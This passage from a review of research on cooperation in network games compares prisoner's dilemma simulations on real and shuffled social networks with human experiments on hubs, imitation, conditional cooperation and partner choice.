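| Cooperation as temptation rises from 1 to 2 | Falls from nearly 100% to about 15% | Varies by at most 10%, except at exactly 2 |
| Compared with the shuffled network | Higher near 1, lower near 2 | Lower at low temptation, higher at high temptation |

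The two shuffled networks had very similar levels of cooperation, although one's degree distribution had an exponential tail and the other's had a much heavier one. The large difference between the original networks therefore came mostly from how their links were arranged. Clustering can't explain this difference, because the original networks have almost equal clustering coefficients. Lozano and colleagues show the comparison with the shuffled networks only as curves, so the sizes of the gaps are hard to state precisely. The result also comes from simulations with one imitation rule, under which cooperation on BA networks is erratic.

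To explain the difference, they divided each network into communities by maximizing modularity, the share of links inside communities minus the share expected if links were random but degrees stayed the same. The email communities had many links to one another and members with fairly similar numbers of contacts, while the PGP communities had few links to one another and many contained a local hub. A measure of how far the best-connected member stood above the community average was about 5 in the email network and ranged from 5 to 35 across the PGP communities.

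A local hub stabilizes its community because most members are linked to it and tend to copy it. If a member copies an outsider instead, the hub's influence makes it harder for the new behavior to spread. Without local hubs, a community's behavior depends more on its links to other communities.

### Artificial communities

Lozano and colleagues tested this explanation on four artificial networks, each with 10,000 agents in 75 communities. Inside a community, the links were either random or grown with the BA model, which creates local hubs. They added either few or many links between communities.

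| | Few links between communities | Many links between communities |
|---|---|---|
| No local hubs | Low maximum, steep fall as temptation rises | Steep fall, like the email network |
| Local hubs | About 50% at every temptation, like the PGP network | High cooperation |

The artificial networks had clustering coefficients of only 0.03 to 0.09 but reproduced the contrast between the two real networks. Communities can therefore have this effect without many triangles.

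The test doesn't fully separate the effect of local hubs from the effect of the number of contacts, though. With communities of about 133 agents and the stated link probability of 0.15, each agent has about 20 contacts inside a random community, compared with about 6 in a BA community. Earlier simulations showed that more contacts often reduce cooperation, so part of the benefit credited to local hubs may come from having fewer contacts.

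The steady 50% may also reflect the starting conditions, in which half the agents cooperated. When communities with local hubs have few links between them, agents may keep their initial behavior. Such a network preserves existing cooperation despite the temptation to defect, but it may also preserve existing defection.

### A network of co-authors

Tomassini's group had objected to scale-free graphs as models of social networks. In *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network* (2007), Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini ran simulations on a real network, the co-authorships of 942 scientists in genetic programming, a branch of computer science. Agents compared total payoffs and were more likely to copy a contact who earned much more.

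Cooperation depended heavily on P, the payoff each of two defectors receives. With a temptation of 1.3, about 73% of agents cooperated when P was 0.1, but only about 15% did when it was 0.2. The earlier two-hub example suggests why. A defecting hub whose 20 contacts all defect earns nothing when P is 0, 2 when P is 0.1, and 4 when P is 0.2. A cooperator with three cooperating contacts earns 3, so the hub has a reason to copy it when P is 0.1 but not when it is 0.2.

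Members of the same tightly knit community mostly behaved alike, and cooperators tended to hold the best-connected positions. Luthi and colleagues switched a well-connected agent and all its like-minded contacts to the opposite behavior. At a temptation of 1.5 and P = 0.1, cooperation sometimes dropped substantially but tended to recover. At 1.7 and 1.9, it fluctuated more but still tended to return to its earlier level.

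They concluded that clustering and tight communities make such networks favorable to cooperation. But they didn't compare the network with a shuffled version, and its unequal degrees could have produced much of the cooperation by themselves.

### Jumps between levels of cooperation

An average level of cooperation can also hide how much cooperation varies over time. In *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks* (2003), Holme, Trusina and colleagues simulated the game on networks from two online communities, on an email network and on a small karate club's network. Agents copied their most successful contact but occasionally switched strategy at random. Cooperation stayed near one level for a while, then jumped to another, with brief spikes in between.

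Random changes of strategy by well-connected agents probably caused most of the jumps in cooperation. Holme and colleagues took four moments from a simulation of one online community and tested what would happen if a single agent switched strategy. Only a few agents could move the whole population to a new level of cooperation, and all the most influential ones had at least 111 contacts. The effect also depended on what the other agents were doing at the time. On average, only about half of the ten best-connected agents were among the ten most influential.

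The hubs in these networks had fewer links to one another than their degrees would predict. For the ten best-connected agents, the mean number of links to others in the top ten was:

| Network | Agents | Measured | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| pussokram.com | 29,341 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| nioki.com | 50,259 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Email | 40,346 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

Holme and colleagues report that shuffled networks still produced spikes but no lasting levels, although they cite unpublished work for this and give no cooperation figures. In BA networks, removing the links among a few of the largest hubs produced similar steps between levels. Adding every missing link among the hubs eliminated the steps and made the spikes larger. If hubs aren't linked, some can cooperate while others defect, which allows several intermediate levels of cooperation. A BA network whose hubs are closely linked can therefore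 fail to reproduce this instability even if its degrees match the real network's.

### Communities under weak selection

When selection is weak and agents compare average payoffs, communities seem to matter less. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, calculated critical benefit-to-cost ratios for groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Selection never favors cooperation in a single such group, but it can if sparse links join several. For two groups of n people joined by a single link, the critical ratio is about n², or 400 for groups of 20. For a ring of L groups, it is about nL/(L − 2), or 25 for ten groups of 20.

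Both results are close to the earlier formula for regular networks, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), if k is about n. That formula does not account for communities. Joining the groups helps mainly because it makes the population larger while hardly changing anyone's number of contacts. Intermediaries are an exception. If two intermediaries form a chain between two large groups, the critical ratio is only about 4n, whereas the degree-based approximation gives about n²/2.

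The same caution applies to the study's four friendship networks, which came from two school grades, a high school and a karate club. Each whole network had a lower critical ratio than any of its communities taken alone, but this may be partly because it was larger. In regular networks where everyone has ten contacts, the critical ratio falls from 16 with 50 people to 12.25 with 100, whether or not the network has communities.

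The earlier approximation from Fotouhi and colleagues shows this directly, because it uses only the population size and the degrees. For one set of block models with three communities, it was within 1% of the exact value with as few as 40 agents. In a population of 100 where people know 80% of their own group and almost nobody else, the critical ratio is about 200 with two groups and 33 with four. Most of this drop occurs because the mean degree falls from about 40 to about 20.

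McAvoy's email network, whose critical ratio was only about 5% above that of its shuffled versions, points the same way.

*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* compares equal and unequal tie strengths on 13 real networks, and *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* compares fixed and changing games on five small ones. Neither separates the effect of how links are arranged from the effect of the degrees. No simulation study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published the size of the gap in cooperation between a real social network and its shuffled version under strong selection, where Lozano and colleagues found the largest differences.

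## Do people cooperate more on networks with hubs?

In the largest experiment on this question, people cooperated no more on a network with hubs than on a grid where everyone had four neighbors. They seem to have responded to what their neighbors did rather than to what their neighbors earned, unlike the agents in most simulations. But the hubs were small, and the players couldn't see a hub's total earnings, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the very large hubs of a BA network.

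### A grid and a network with hubs

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 grid and 604 on an uneven network, where the number of neighbors ranged from 2 to 16 and followed a power law with exponent 2.7.

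In each round, every student chose either to cooperate with all their neighbors or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 10/7, or about 1.43. In the first simulations, at least 90% of agents on BA networks cooperated permanently at that temptation.

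The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbors. Cooperation was nearly identical on the two networks: it started at about 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then fell slowly to about 30%. The same students then played 59 rounds in which their neighbors changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start.

A few students cooperated in more than 70% of rounds and many in less than 20%, but this spread did not differ significantly between the two networks. On the uneven network, students with more neighbors did not cooperate significantly more or less than others. This is weak evidence about hubs, though, because a power law with this exponent and range would give only about 17 of the 604 students ten or more neighbors.

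### Responding to actions instead of earnings

The students' next moves didn't depend on the differences in earnings they saw around them. They depended on the student's own last move and, less strongly, on how many neighbors had just cooperated. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. The straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the choices give these chances of cooperating in the next round:

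| Own last move | Neighbors who cooperated | Grid | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | None | 46% | 48% |
| Cooperated | All | 58% | 60% |
| Defected | None | 35% | 31% |
| Defected | All | 20% | 28% |

A rough calculation shows why such players would make the network nearly irrelevant. Suppose a share c of the population cooperates and everyone sees that same share among their neighbors. On the uneven network, the level that reproduces itself from one round to the next satisfies

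c = c(0.475 + 0.126c) + (1 − c)(0.309 − 0.027c).

The solution is about 39%, compared with 37% for the grid. Both lie between the 60% at which cooperation started and the 30% at which it ended, as expected for rules averaged over all the rounds. The number of neighbors doesn't appear in the equation, so a hub with 16 neighbors and a student with two respond the same way if half of their neighbors cooperate. The hub's larger income also has no effect on other students' choices.

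An earlier experiment, reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), found the same behavior. It placed 169 university students on a 13 × 13 grid with eight neighbors each and used the same payoffs, in euro cents. Cooperation began above 50% and settled at around 20%, about the same level as when neighbors changed every round.

More than 70% of the students' moves matched those of their best-earning neighbor, but with only two actions to choose from, many moves would match without imitation. Grujić and colleagues moved the players to random places on the grid a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of moves, and the moves matched about as often. In the questionnaires, no student claimed to have copied the best neighbor. When simulated agents on the same grid copied their best-earning neighbor, cooperation either disappeared or became almost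 universal, and neither happened among the students. Grujić and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't strictly rule out imitation.

The students also followed different strategies. In a second run with fixed neighbors, 91 were conditional cooperators, 69 defected always or most of the time, and nine cooperated always or most of the time. A simulation with this mix of types settled at 23% cooperation, close to the observed level. It also reproduced the spread of earnings, which a simulation with one average type of player did not.

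*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) applies the same idea to other networks. In simulations with a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a population with no network. The Aragón experiment tested this prediction, and the level of cooperation matched it. The simulation did not predict the slow decline after the first few rounds, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators gradually turning into defectors.

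Why people behave this way is less clear. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) attributes the pattern to people learning from the results of their own moves, without needing to compare themselves with a richer neighbor. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) accounts for the Aragón results with players who weigh their own gain against a wish to conform. Since several psychological rules can produce the same decline, we can't determine which one people follow from the overall level of cooperation.

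### When fixed neighbors help

Experiments on networks without hubs have also given conflicting results. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, ran ten-round public goods games online with 24 players at a time. Every player had five neighbors, but the five networks ranged from separate, fully connected groups (clustering coefficient 1) to a random network with few triangles (0.09). Average contributions changed over the rounds in much the same way on all five.

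Suri and Watts then replaced four of the players with computer players that either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Those that contributed everything raised their neighbors' contributions, and those that contributed nothing lowered them. Triangles in the network made neighbors' contributions more alike but not higher, because people copied low contributions as readily as high ones.

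Their results also cast doubt on how far one generous person's influence reaches. People with two fully generous neighbors gave more than people with none but less than people with one, which suggests that some of them free-rode. People two steps away from the generous players gave no more than usual. In the first simulations, by contrast, a cooperating hub led its contacts, and eventually other hubs, to cooperate.

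Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that earlier experiments had mostly used payoffs under which theory predicts that cooperation will fail anyway. They tested the rule from weak-selection theory that cooperation succeeds on a regular network if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is greater than k, the number of neighbors. Their players were arranged in a ring and saw their neighbors' choices and total earnings.

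In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale had two neighbors each and played 50 rounds with a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbors but declined when neighbors changed every round. The second experiment had 1,163 online players and 15 rounds, and it tested all nine combinations of 2, 4 or 6 neighbors (k) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilized in the second half of the game only when neighbors were fixed and b/c was greater than k.

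One possible reason is that people who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it could keep cooperating in small clusters, even without imitation. A cooperator gives up c points for each of k neighbors, so when b is greater than ck, a single cooperating neighbor makes up for the whole loss. For example, with two neighbors, c = 10 and b = 60, a cooperator gives up 20 points and gets 60 back from one cooperating neighbor.

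Rand and colleagues compare games that aren't donation games by replacing b/c with (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), which equals b/c in the donation game. The Aragón payoffs give a ratio of 17/3, or about 5.67.

| Players and network | Neighbors per player | b/c or equivalent | Did cooperation hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale students, ring | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Online players, ring, b/c above k | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes |
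| Online players, ring, b/c at or below k | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No |
| Online public goods games, five networks | 5 | 2.67 | No |
| University students, 13 × 13 grid | 8 | 5.67 | No |
| Aragón students, 25 × 25 grid | 4 | 5.67 | No |
| Aragón students, uneven network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | No |

The objection about payoffs explains most of the failures well, but not those in Aragón. The stricter condition for uneven networks replaces k with the average number of neighbors that a neighbor has, and even that average is only about 4.6 for the power law the researchers used.

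Rand and colleagues suggest that the high school students may have experimented more than older players. Clusters of cooperators can't last if their members defect at random. In the ring experiments where b/c was greater than k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time. At that rate, theory requires a b/c ratio of 4.99 instead of 4 for players with four neighbors. The fitted line for the Aragón grid implies a switching rate of about 42%, far too high for clusters to survive. This may be why cooperation failed there, but it doesn't explain why the students switched so often.

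Rand and colleagues also point out that the Aragón team ran each network only once. This could matter because early differences between groups can last. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Groups separated early into high and low contributors and rarely converged afterwards. With one run per network, a chance difference in the early rounds could hide an effect of the network or create one. The risk is smaller with 600 players than with five, because local differences partly average out, but two runs can't show how much results vary.

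The ring experiments show that fixed neighbors can help people cooperate. They didn't test hubs, because everyone on a given ring had the same number of neighbors. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* applies a similar design to language models and reports the opposite result.

### Small hubs with hidden earnings

The largest hub in the Aragón network had 16 neighbors. By the earlier mean-field estimates, the largest hub in a network of 604 people with a mean degree of 4 would have about 49 neighbors if the network were BA and about 15 if it were exponential. The students' degrees therefore followed a power law only up to about the largest degree expected in an exponential network. The experiment compared a regular network with a moderately uneven one, so it can't show how a much larger hub would affect cooperation.

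The way the screen displayed earnings is a more serious problem for testing the first simulations. To stop students from working out how many neighbors others had, the software divided each neighbor's earnings by that neighbor's number of contacts and multiplied the result by the viewer's own number. Suppose a student at a hub cooperates and has 16 neighbors, 14 of whom also cooperate. That student earns 14 × 7 = 98 units, but a neighbor with two contacts sees 98/16 × 2, or about 12. If this neighbor defects while both contacts cooperate, the neighbor earns 20 and has no reason to envy the student at the hub.

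The students therefore saw average payoffs. In simulations using average payoffs, cooperation on BA networks practically disappeared above a temptation of 1.2, and the temptation here was 1.43. Imitation based on the displayed earnings would thus also lead to low cooperation on the uneven network. The stronger evidence against imitation comes from the individual choices and from the 13 × 13 grid, where everyone had eight neighbors, so totals and averages gave the same ranking.

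The small number of rounds is another limitation. In the earlier two-hub example, a defecting hub took about 50 generations to copy its cooperating neighbor, roughly the length of the Aragón experiment. The simulations often ran for thousands of generations. But more rounds would have helped only if the students had begun to imitate success, and more of them defected as the experiment went on.

The players were also anonymous strangers, placed at random and told that they would never learn who their neighbors were. Friends can talk, know each other's reputations and meet again after the game. A player who must treat all neighbors alike can't punish one defector without hurting the other neighbors. These conditions match the simulations, so they are fair for testing the models, but they make the results a poor guide to how much people cooperate in their own social networks.

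### Choosing partners

Letting people choose their partners has a clearer effect on cooperation than the shape of a fixed network. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, but not when they could change them only rarely. Players tended to drop defectors and form links with cooperators. This resembles the earlier simulations in which cooperation prevailed only if agents changed ties fast enough.

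In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation started at 69.5% on average. It fell to 42.8% by round 15 on fixed networks, but only to 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations about which links to change.

How behavior spreads may also depend on how much control players have over their ties. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbors when ties were relatively fixed. When players had more control over their ties, selfishness still spread, but players were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbors did.

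If players reward cooperators with links, being a hub is partly a result of cooperating. Players can also create uneven networks for other reasons. In *Endogenous network formation in local public goods* (2025), players who differed from one another formed networks with a well-connected core and a sparse periphery. In networks that players form themselves, a correlation between degree and cooperation wouldn't show that hubs make others cooperate.

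### Who holds the hubs

*Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the degrees directly, although it measured fairness instead of cooperation. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of 100 and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Each group had 24 proposers and 24 responders. In the first stage, partners changed every round, and the six responders who demanded the most became the "leaders". In the second stage, partners stayed fixed.

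| Network in the second stage | Responders' links | Position of the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4 each | Random |
| Uneven | 7 for six responders, 3 for the other 18 | Poorly connected places |
| Uneven | The same | The six best-connected places |

Offers were highest, at 47.9 on average, when leaders held the best-connected positions, and lowest on the regular network. Most proposers chose roughly the offer that would have earned them the most against their neighbors' demands in the previous round. A leader with seven links could therefore push seven proposers toward fair offers, and other responders linked to those proposers then raised their own demands.

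This is the best experimental evidence that hubs can change behavior, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Han and colleagues never placed the leaders at random on the uneven network, so every comparison with the regular network changes both the degrees and the leaders' positions. The three treatments also had only 144 responders in total, in six groups. Responders could punish a particular proposer by refusing an unfair offer, which the players in Aragón couldn't do. Comparing seven links with three also can't distinguish the effect of a power-law tail from that of an exponential one.

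Field data also suggest that cooperation around hubs varies with the hubs' traits. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* analyzes data from GitHub, where programmers share code, and treats work on other people's projects as cooperation. Average cooperation around the best-connected 5% of developers ranged from 0.33 to 0.54, depending on estimates of how firmly a developer kept to their own behavior and whether they drew on information from neighbors. It was highest around hubs who did both. The data are observational, so cooperative surroundings may have shaped the hubs rather than the reverse. The analysis also compares hubs to other hubs rather than networks with hubs to networks without them.

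Easley and Guilfoos (2026), in *Cooperation in a Public Goods Game Across Network Structures*, registered an experiment for June and July 2026 that randomly assigns players' roles and the network configuration. Assigning roles randomly would help separate the effect of a position from the effect of the person who holds it.
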